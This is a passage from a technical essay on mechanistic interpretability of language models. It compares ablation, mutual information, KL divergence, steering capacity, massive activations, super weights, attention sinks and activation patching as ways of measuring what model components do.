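When the enabler is on half the time, the output has the same distribution as in the DNA example, with an entropy of 2 bits. Setting the enabler reduces the entropy to an average of 1 bit, so the enabler's score is 1 bit. If the enabler is held at its actual value, it doesn't vary, so its score is 0. Mutual information therefore distinguishes the enabler from the selector, which ablation could not do.

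The relay and the selector each have 2 bits of influence and a perfect one-to-one mapping, so neither measure distinguishes them. Finer calculations of the same kind would not help, because they depend only on the effects of setting a component.

The background also affects these numbers. In the four-station radio example, if the enabler is off half the time while the experimenter varies the selector, the selector's score falls from 2 bits to 1, the same as the enabler's. Calcott's approach avoids this tie by stating the selector's influence separately for each state of the enabler, as 2 bits when the enabler is on and 0 when it is off.

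Causal information gain gives an odd result for ablation. If the experimenter always switches the enabler off, the output is always blank. Uncertainty about the output falls from 2 bits to 0, so the enabler's gain is 2 bits, the same as the selector's. The enabler controls the output in the sense of making it predictable, but it still cannot select a digit.

### Information read from activations

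Researchers often apply information measures to language models without intervening on them. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with ablation in five models. Each prompt contained a record with a website's domain name and IP address (the number that identifies a computer on the internet) and asked for one of the two. Kadir and colleagues first used ablation to find attention heads that mattered for the task, then ranked the neurons inside those heads in two ways. A "neuron" here is one of the numbers in a head's output, not a unit in an MLP layer.

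One ranking used information gain. Kadir and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation on these retrieval prompts and on prompts with a simple sum, such as 67 + 14, and sorted the activations into eight bins. The score was

information gain = H(Y) − H(Y | bin),

where Y is the type of prompt. This is the mutual information between the activation and the type of prompt, with no hat on either variable.

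The other ranking set each neuron to zero and measured how much less likely the right answer became:

ablation effect = average of [log P(answer) − log P(answer, neuron set to zero)].

Here P(answer) is the probability of the answer's first token. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons differed but were in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads.

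Looking only at the top neuron may exaggerate the disagreement. In four of the models, the neuron with the largest ablation effect also distinguished retrieval prompts from others well, with an AUC of at least 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Several neurons may therefore carry overlapping information, as Kadir and colleagues suggest, and small differences could determine which one ranks first. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where the neuron with the largest ablation effect had an AUC of 0.665, about the same as randomly chosen neurons, although the head as a whole had an AUC of 1. Kadir and colleagues ran the procedure only once per model.

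Information gain and the ablation effect measure different things even where their rankings agree, and neither measures specificity. Information gain relates a neuron to the type of prompt. With two types it cannot exceed 1 bit, and a neuron could reach that maximum by detecting whether the prompt contains a record, without affecting which address the model gives. The ablation effect comes from an intervention, but that intervention only sets the neuron to zero. Measuring specificity would require setting the neuron to many values and checking whether the model gave correspondingly different addresses.

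To guard against enablers, Kadir and colleagues kept only heads whose removal hurt retrieval more than it hurt three other tasks, including arithmetic, on average. This test would exclude a head that every answer depends on equally, but not one that merely passes the address along.

### KL divergence as an output measure

The ablation effect used by Kadir and colleagues registers only changes in the probability of the right answer. Researchers who want to register any change in the output often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the probability of token t in the normal run and q(t) is its probability in the run with the intervention, then

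KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)].

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Berlin" 0.1. If an intervention swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is about 2.5 bits. If it instead moves 0.8 of probability from "Paris" to a meaningless token, the divergence is about 2.9 bits. The divergence measures how far the output moved, but it can be similar for a change to another capital and a collapse into nonsense. An enabler can therefore have a very large KL score.

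The mutual information I(Ĉ; E) is an average of KL divergences. There is one divergence for each value of the component, and it measures how far the resulting output distribution is from the average distribution over all the values. Specificity therefore compares the results of many interventions with one another, whereas an ablation score compares one intervention with the normal run.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

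*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) examines why some directions in a model's activations strongly affect its output while others have almost no effect. In steering, researchers take a direction v associated with a concept, such as refusal, and add it to the activation h to make the model express that concept more.

Shafran and Geva measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. This total is Σ r(t) p(t), where p(t) is the probability of token t, and r(t) is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others.

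A small step along v changes the logit of each token t by some amount u(t). To a first approximation u = Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h. Raising every logit equally would leave the probabilities unchanged, so what matters is how much a token's logit rises compared with the average:

Δp(t) ≈ p(t) [u(t) − ū], where ū = Σ p(t) u(t).

Summing over the concept's tokens gives

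Σ r(t) p(t) [u(t) − ū] = Cov(r, u).

This is the covariance of r and u over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change in expression ≈ σ(u) × σ(r) × Corr(r, u).

Shafran and Geva call these three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

Capacity, σ(u), measures how unevenly the step shifts the logits of likely tokens. Responsiveness, σ(r), is the same for every direction. It equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is greatest when P is one half and close to zero when the model is already almost certain to express the concept or almost certain not to. Alignment is a correlation, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and it is negative when the step favours other tokens over the concept's own.

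Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.2, "blue" 0.5 and "red" 0.3, and the concept is green. A step that raises only the logit of "green", by 0.1, has a capacity of 0.04, a responsiveness of 0.4 and an alignment of 1, so the probability of "green" rises by about 0.016. A step that raises only the logit of "blue" by 0.1 has a larger capacity, 0.05, but its alignment is −0.5, so the probability of "green" falls by about 0.01.

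Capacity also determines the KL divergence for small steps. If the logits change by αu(t), the new probabilities are proportional to p(t) e^(αu(t)), and the divergence works out as

KL(p‖q) = log Σ p(t) e^(αu(t)) − αū ≈ (α²/2) σ(u)².

For a direction v, σ(u)² = vᵀGv, where G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. G describes how sensitive the output is to a small step in any direction from the current activation. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

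### Testing the three factors

Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families) and 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, another language model wrote texts that expressed it and neutral texts that did not. Shafran and Geva mainly found directions by subtracting the average activation on the neutral texts from the average on the concept's texts. They also used linear probes to get a second set of directions.

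They first checked whether each factor behaved as expected. Capacity closely predicted the KL divergence caused by steps of various sizes in random directions. The effective number of directions to which the output was sensitive was only 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions changed with the context.

Responsiveness also had a strong effect. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. This held for both random directions and concept directions, so the limit on which tokens gain probability seems to come mainly from the context.

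Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote a concept in one context and tested it in another. It achieved at most 40% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. The effect of a fixed direction on its concept is therefore not very stable, in the philosophers' sense.

The main experiment combined the factors. Shafran and Geva steered the models towards each concept on 16,000 passages of web text, then compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. Low capacity reduced the gain in the concept's probability by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, adding a concept's direction could make the model express the concept less. When all three factors were low, steering had almost no effect.

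Part of this result follows from the algebra, since a product is small when one of its factors is small. The algebra strictly applies only to very small steps, but the experiment shows that it remains a good guide for larger ones. The experiment also shows that, in practice, each factor can be low while the others are high.

A position can have high capacity but low alignment. In one example, the prompt says that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. Shafran and Geva added the direction for green at different positions and measured the effect on the probability that the model would answer "green". The last position had the highest capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. At the earlier word "green", the alignment was 0.88 and the first-order effect was 3.2 times as large.

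Probes may find directions that the later layers ignore, so Shafran and Geva also used capacity to improve them. They trained "causal probes" that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. The median improvement in steering over ordinary probes ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe picks up therefore has little influence on the output. However, causal probes often did about as well as the simple difference between averages.

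### How close capacity comes to specificity

Of the three factors, capacity is the closest to specificity, and for small steps the connection is exact. Suppose an experimenter chooses the step size α at random, with an average of zero and a small standard deviation s. The mutual information between α and the next token is then approximately

I(α̂; token) ≈ (s²/2) σ(u)² nats.

Capacity is therefore a local version of the measure that Griffiths and colleagues proposed, where s describes the intervention distribution. Computing its value in bits still requires choosing s.

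Capacity measures how the output responds to small changes around the current activation, so it can be zero even for a component the model depends on completely. For example, later layers may only need the component's activation to be above some threshold. When the activation is well above the threshold, small changes have no effect and the capacity is zero, yet removing the component could ruin every answer. When the activation is just above the threshold, the same component could have a very high capacity.

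Capacity also does not count how many different outputs a component can select. A direction that only moves the model between "Paris" and "Berlin" can have as much capacity as one that helps choose among two hundred capitals. Alignment adds some of the missing information, but only for one concept at a time. A better test of specificity would set the component to the values it takes for France, Germany, Japan and so on, and check whether the model names each country's capital.

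A relay could pass even that test. Capacity, responsiveness and alignment all depend on the current output and on the computation *after* the component. If a relay copies a selector's activation exactly, and the selector affects the output only through the relay, the same step in either activation changes the logits in the same way, so all three factors are identical for the two components.

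## Ablation and the choice of replacement value

A model can depend completely on a component even when small changes to its activation have no effect. Ablation makes a larger change by replacing the whole activation. The researcher has to choose the replacement value, because later layers still need an input even though ablation is often described as removing the component. This choice can change the component's score from very large to almost zero.

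### Four replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's activation on input x. Researchers most often replace it in one of three ways:

- Zero ablation sets it to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to μ, its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to A(x′), its value on some other input x′ that the researcher picks at random.

An activation can be written as A(x) = μ + d(x), where μ is the average over inputs and d(x) is the deviation on input x. Zero ablation removes both terms, which tests whether the network needs the component's output at all. Mean ablation removes only d(x), which tests whether the network needs the output to vary. Resample ablation keeps μ but takes the deviation from a different input, so the output still varies by the usual amount. This tests whether the network needs the specific value computed for the current input.

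A simple case shows how far the three scores can diverge. Suppose the activation is a single number with variance σ², the network multiplies it by w and adds it to the output, and the score is the average squared change in the output. The scores are then

- zero ablation: w²(μ² + σ²)
- mean ablation: w²σ²
- resample ablation: 2w²σ²

If w is 1, μ is 10 and σ is 0.1, the scores are 100.01 for zero ablation, 0.01 for mean ablation and 0.02 for resampling. Only the zero-ablation score includes the constant part. The resampling score is twice the mean-ablation score because the replacement value also varies around the mean. Real networks are not linear, so these exact ratios don't apply to them.

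Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a fourth value. They argue that a replacement can do harm both by deleting information about the input and by "spoofing" the later layers with false information. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, and the model relies on one component to tell them apart. If the information is missing, the best the model can do is give each answer a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of 1 bit. If the researcher inserts the other input's activation, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

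Optimal ablation tries to measure deletion alone. It sets the component to the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(output with A set to a, normal output).

Here L is a loss such as the KL divergence. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. The resulting score is never higher than the score from zero, mean or resample ablation. Those methods use either one constant or a value drawn independently of the input, and the average loss over many constants cannot be lower than the loss from the best one. Optimal ablation therefore measures how much the network's performance depends on the component's information about the input, when the component is replaced by the constant that gives the lowest loss.

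The difference is large in practice. Li and Janson scored the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on prompts where the model must identify which of two people receives something. For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 33% of the mean-ablation score, 18% of the resampling score and 11% of the zero-ablation score, so a better constant could have avoided most of the damage that the usual methods measure.

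Li and Janson attribute all of this repairable damage to spoofing, but that label fits resampling better than zero ablation. If a network relies on a constant μ, setting the component to zero removes something the network needs, which is not obviously the same as giving it false information.

### The toy network with other values

Switching off any component of the toy network reduces its accuracy to 0%. Other replacement values give different results:

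| Component | Switched off | Value from a random input | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Relay | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Enabler | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The enabler is on in every ordinary run, so resampling replaces "on" with "on". On a random pair of digits, the selector and the relay are each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a resampled value for either one matches the right answer a quarter of the time. Resampling therefore distinguishes the enabler from the selector, as mutual information did when the enabler kept its actual value, but it still doesn't distinguish the selector from the relay.

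The selector also shows why zero and the mean can be awkward replacement values. Its mean is 1.5, which is not a digit. Setting it to the digit 0 gives 25% accuracy, while switching it off gives 0%. In a real network, an activation of zero might work like "off" or like an ordinary value, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

A component can also score low under resampling because its value barely varies across the test inputs. If every test pair added up to 3, the selector would always hold a 3 and resampling it would change nothing. The same problem arose with Weber's red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. Testing a language model only on prompts about France could give a score near zero for the component that supplies the country.

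### Massive activations

Some components of language models behave much like the toy enabler. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few numbers in the residual stream are enormous. They call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. On a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B has at most four of these among about 40,000 numbers at a given layer. They occur in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

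These values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the average. An activation of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln P(actual next token), so a perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-13B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered its average accuracy on five question sets from 71.9% to 37.5%. Setting the activations to their averages left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.9%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

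Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which makes such figures look more extreme than they are. The rise from 4.88 to 5,729 is an increase of about 7 nats in that loss. A model that guessed evenly among LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000, so the damaged model still does better than even guessing.

The effect of zeroing massive activations varies widely between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that it raised perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, which means the model was confidently predicting wrong tokens. Perplexity rose from 10.89 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Setting the activations to their averages instead changed perplexity by at most about 0.02 in any model on the same text. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict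 which models zeroing would harm, so even an enormous activation may be dispensable.

Mean ablation closely resembles Waters's test, which gives every member of a population the same value of a cause. Here the population is a set of texts. Setting the massive activations to their means barely changes how well the model predicts each text, so they seem to account for almost none of the difference in its predictions between texts.

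### Attention sinks

Massive activations affect the model partly through attention. An attention head computes a score for each token it can read from, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, so its weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. In many models, most of the weight then goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call a token that attracts a lot of attention while carrying little information an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that in widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

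Suppose the sink has a score of 7 and 100 other tokens each have a score of 0. The sink gets 92% of the weight. Without the sink, the head would spread its weight evenly over the 100 irrelevant tokens and add their average to the residual stream. If one of these tokens becomes relevant and its score rises to 10, it gets 95% of the weight and the sink gets 5%. The sink's constant score works as a threshold that a relevant token has to exceed.

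*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how a massive activation can produce such a token. The normalisation before each layer divides a token's vector by a measure of its length. If a few numbers are thousands of times larger than the others, they determine the length, and the division shrinks the rest to almost nothing. On every prompt, the heads therefore receive nearly the same vector from the first token, and they can learn to give it a high attention score. The division also cancels changes in overall size, which helps explain why a variation of 6% matters so little.

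Training experiments give better evidence than ablation about what these constants are for. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every head could attend to an extra, learned option that did not come from any token. This version performed as well as the ordinary one and developed no massive activations. This suggests that the ordinary model uses massive activations to supply such an option.

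Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and changed one part of the design at a time. An additional normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Sinks remained about as common, and perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.8. In another version, a gate controlled by the current token could turn down each head's output. This removed the sinks and the massive activations with little loss in performance.

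Language modelling therefore does not require massive activations or sinks. A high zero-ablation score shows that one trained network depends on them, but a network with a different design might do the same task without them.

An ablation score doesn't show how the network depends on the ablated dimensions. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held three massive dimensions at zero or at their median throughout three models. Average attention to the first token fell from 67.5% to 4.9% in Llama-3-8B, stayed at about 55% in GPT-2, and rose from 64% to 71% in Pythia-410m. The loss rose from between 3 and 4 to between 8 and 14 in all three models, even though GPT-2 and Pythia kept their attention sinks on the first token. Holding random dimensions fixed added at most 0.18. The test used only eight passages, but the changes are very large.

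Li gives one set of results for zero and the median together. The median does damage and the mean does none, possibly because they were computed over different sets of activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the massive activations themselves, so replacing them with the mean preserves them. A median over all token positions would be close to the value at an ordinary token, because only a few tokens have massive activations, and would remove them almost as thoroughly as zero does.

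### Super weights

A single weight can be responsible for a massive activation. In the last step of an MLP layer, each output is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations:

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ xₖ.

If one activation xₖ and the weight Wⱼₖ that multiplies it are both exceptionally large, their product dominates the sum, so yⱼ ≈ Wⱼₖ xₖ. The layer adds this number to the residual stream, where it stays until a late layer cancels it.

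Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in an early layer of Llama-7B to zero. This shrank an unusually large activation by 75%, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211, and lowered average accuracy on seven question sets from 70% to 35%. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights raised perplexity only to 6.08.

Removing one weight can do this much damage because so much of the later computation depends on the number it produces. Without that weight, Llama-7B gave far more probability to common words and punctuation, including about ten times as much to commas. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the prompt says summer is hot and asks for a word to describe winter. The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9%.

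The massive activation explains only part of the weight's effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy. The same weight also multiplies activations at every other token, so some of its effect probably occurs at those tokens.

Unlike an activation, a weight has the same value on every input, so mean and resample ablation would replace it with itself. Scoring a weight therefore requires replacing it with a different value, such as zero. Because a weight doesn't vary between prompts, it can't be an actual difference maker between them, however much damage its removal does.

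### How general super weights are

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, first checked whether the positions of super weights depend on the prompt, since the original method used only one. They ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded which weights produced the largest activation spikes. (Their introduction gives 20 passages, but the methods and results give 1,000.) Nine positions produced a spike on every passage. The next most consistent did so on 63% of passages, and 58 positions did so at least once.

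The core set is therefore a stable property of the trained model. This stability doesn't show that the model needs all nine weights, because a spike can appear consistently and still do nothing useful. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B.

Subramanian and colleagues then set weights to zero in ten models. In five of them, they used the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and this severely damaged the models. The accuracy column shows results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing gives about 25%.

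| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy even though its perplexity became far worse. The test only requires the right option to be more probable than the other three, and a model can meet this requirement even when it can no longer write sensible text. The choice of output measure therefore matters as much here as the choice of replacement value.

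In the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues instead zeroed the two weights with the largest magnitude. Perplexity hardly changed, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in every language model, but they also chose the weights differently in these five models, and they acknowledge that choosing by magnitude may miss the critical weights.

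It probably did in at least two cases. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B were unaffected by the loss of their largest weights. But when Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in the same models, perplexity rose from 9.07 to 6,249 in the 1B model and from 7.26 to 18,441 in the 3B model. These models depend on a few extreme activations, even if no single weight produces them.

### Training only the important weights

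Subramanian and colleagues tested whether adjusting only the few weights on which so much seems to depend could be an efficient way to improve a model at a task. They trained those weights in OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy questions and kept all the others fixed. They compared the results with two controls in the same type of matrix. One trained weights at random positions, and the other used LoRA, which adjusts all the weights of a matrix together through two much smaller matrices.

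| Weights that training could change | Number trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super weight positions | 100 | 25.3% |
| Super weight positions | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super weight positions and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.6% |
| Random positions | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Whole matrices, through LoRA | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

Training the supposedly important weights reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while training the same number of random weights improved it. OLMo-7B also fell from 73% to about 26% when only its supposedly important weights could change. Each of the two controls was run only once, on the smaller model.

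Subramanian and colleagues say in their results section that they chose the trained weights by magnitude, but in their limitations section they say that they used the original coordinates. The original list contains only two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so most of the thousands of trained positions cannot have been super weights in that sense. All the runs also used the same learning rate. Changing a weight that multiplies a very large activation has a larger effect on the output, so smaller steps might have done less harm.

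Even so, the experiment shows that weights with a high ablation score may not be a good place to change a model's answers, even though the model depends heavily on them. We would expect this if the weights were enablers, like a calculator's battery, which the calculator needs but which doesn't determine its answers. The result doesn't prove that they are enablers, because changing finely tuned selectors separately could also ruin a model.

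### Can a constant have a job?

Massive activations look much more like the toy enabler than the selector. Across prompts, they vary little and that variation has little effect, so they are only potential difference makers. Their specificity over their normal values must therefore be close to zero.

Their specificity over a wider range is less certain. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that moderate increases improved accuracy very slightly. The weights therefore seem to control how well the model works in general rather than which answer it gives. A direct test would set the massive activation to many values and check whether each led to a different answer.

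But a component that makes no difference between prompts may still have a particular function. Induction heads, for example, look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Li found that three such heads in GPT-2 put 79% to 97% of their attention weight on the first token in ordinary text. When the text contained a repeated random sequence, they put 84% to 93% on the relevant earlier token. Attending to the first token lets these heads do almost nothing until there is something to copy.

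Waters's definition can accommodate this because it is relative to a population. Across prompts, the massive activation at the first token is always present, so it explains no differences. Across the tokens of one prompt, it is present at the first token and absent at most others, and in Llama-3-8B it largely determines which token receives the spare attention. The activation is therefore an actual difference maker for where the heads attend, but not for whether the model answers "Paris" or "Berlin".

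The right description of this job is also fairly general. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in random seed. Within each copy, the three largest dimensions at the sink settled early in training and did not depend on the text, but they were completely different from one copy to another. A proportional description would include the fact that a few dimensions at the sink are very large, but not which ones.

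Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose another function for massive activations in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that these activations keep a network's internal states away from points where a small change in the input would switch neurons on or off. In a small GPT model, they zeroed the four largest activations and then made small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. The share of predictions that survived these changes fell from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 57%. But accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 63% to 26%, so the loss of robustness could be part of more general damage.

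Mean and resample ablation would miss any of these functions, because they leave a constant in place. Li and Janson's version of zero ablation would also miss part of them, since it leaves every component unchanged at the padding token that starts each prompt. They reason that a value that is the same on every input carries no information about the input. That makes sense for finding components that distinguish one prompt from another, but it excludes the position where a sink most often forms. Ordinary zero ablation does detect the constant, but it gives the same large score whether the constant lets heads do nothing, makes the model robust, or does something else. The experiment on GPT-2 with the extra attention option is more informative, because it shows whether the massive activations still develop when one proposed function is supplied in another way.

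## Activation patching and interactions between components

Ablation can show that a network depends on a component's output, but not which information in that output matters. In activation patching, which is more selective, the researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, then copies a component's activation from one run into the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Copying in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark, while using an Italian version of the original prompt locates components that track the language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts scores zero, even if the model needs it to produce the answer. Patching therefore misses components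 that are needed but normally do the same thing on every prompt, unless the second prompt happens to switch them off. Resample ablation has the same limitation.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers call the run on the prompt of interest the clean run and the run on the contrasting prompt the corrupted run. They can copy activations from either run into the other.

Noising damages a clean run:

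1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, but replace the component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the output falls from its clean value.

Denoising repairs a corrupted run:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace the component's activation with the saved one.
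3. Measure how far the output rises from its corrupted value.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the component is sufficient to restore that behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results for the same component.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why by using causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M(a) the component's activation on a. Y(a) is the output measure on the clean prompt, such as the logit difference, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the same measure when the component has its corrupted activation. Denoising estimates the pure indirect effect:

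PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

Noising estimates the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

The difference between them is the interaction term:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

So NIE = PIE + INT. (Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE, so the name alone doesn't settle which quantity a paper reports.)

*The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* gives a medical example of the distinction between pure mediation and interaction. Smoking may cause strokes partly by widening the venules, which are very small veins. This is pure mediation if wide venules cause strokes even in people who don't smoke, and an interaction if they cause strokes only in smokers.

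Both scores measure the effect of switching the component between the same two activations, PIE when everything around it is corrupted and NIE when everything around it is clean. This reading is safer than that of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who present PIE as the component's own effect and INT as something extra that noising captures. The formulas are symmetrical, so one could just as well start from NIE and say that denoising leaves something out.

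### AND and OR gates

Suppose a component and the rest of the network each supply a signal that is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The component's patching scores then depend on how the output combines the two signals.

| Output | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if both signals are 1 (AND) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if either signal is 1 (OR) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
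| Sum of the two signals | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With an AND gate, restoring the component in a corrupted run has no effect because the other signal is still 0, but corrupting it in a clean run destroys the output. With an OR gate, restoring the component is enough to recover the output, but corrupting it has no effect because the other signal is still 1. The two methods agree only when the signals are added together.

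*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts Pearl and Mackenzie's example of an AND gate, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the active protein works alone, so the pure effect through the protein is zero, although the treatment depends completely on the protein.

Denoising also favours components near the end of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing, but the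 neuron's clean activation already reflects both words. A component that only passes on a finished answer would score well for the same reason.

Suppose the output measure is 1 if the toy network gives the clean answer and 0 otherwise. If the clean and corrupted inputs have different digit sums but both leave the enabler on, the selector and the relay each have a PIE and an NIE of 1, and the enabler scores 0 on both. If the corrupted input also switched the enabler off, all three components would have a PIE of 0 and an NIE of 1. Whether patching can distinguish an enabler from a selector thus depends on the corrupted input, and neither of these corrupted inputs distinguishes the selector from the relay.

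### Why every component has a bypass

Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because each component only adds to the residual stream. Patching an attention head leaves in place what the earlier layers and the other heads in its layer have written. This is the head's bypass, and later layers receive

stream = bypass + component's output,

where the two terms come from different prompts.

If later layers responded linearly, the component would have the same effect whatever the bypass contained. Ordinary nonlinear layers, however, can produce both AND and OR interactions. Suppose the bypass and the component each contribute 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A neuron that responds only to the part of their sum above 1 acts as an AND gate, and a neuron whose response levels off at 1 acts as an OR gate.

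Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for smooth networks:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs in the definition of INT. The interaction is zero if the component doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects are additive.

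The effects of components do usually add up in transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into a network. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Researchers use these programs to test methods for finding circuits, so a method can pass the tests without handling the interactions in a trained model.

The choice of output measure can also create an interaction. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and a component and its bypass each add 2 to the logit difference between them, so INT is zero on that scale. If the logit difference starts at 0, either contribution alone raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 88%, and both together raise it to 98%. Measured in probabilities, PIE is 38 percentage points and NIE is 10, as if the component were partly redundant. If the logit difference starts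 at −4, PIE is 10 points and NIE is 38, as in a partial AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because probabilities distort effects in this way. They also warn that the logit difference can mislead in denoising, because a patch that damages the model may make the wrong answer less likely and so be mistaken for a repair.

### Finding the indirect object

The best-known case of these problems comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

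A simple method for the task is to list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out something like this. They sorted the heads into seven groups:

| Group | Number of heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
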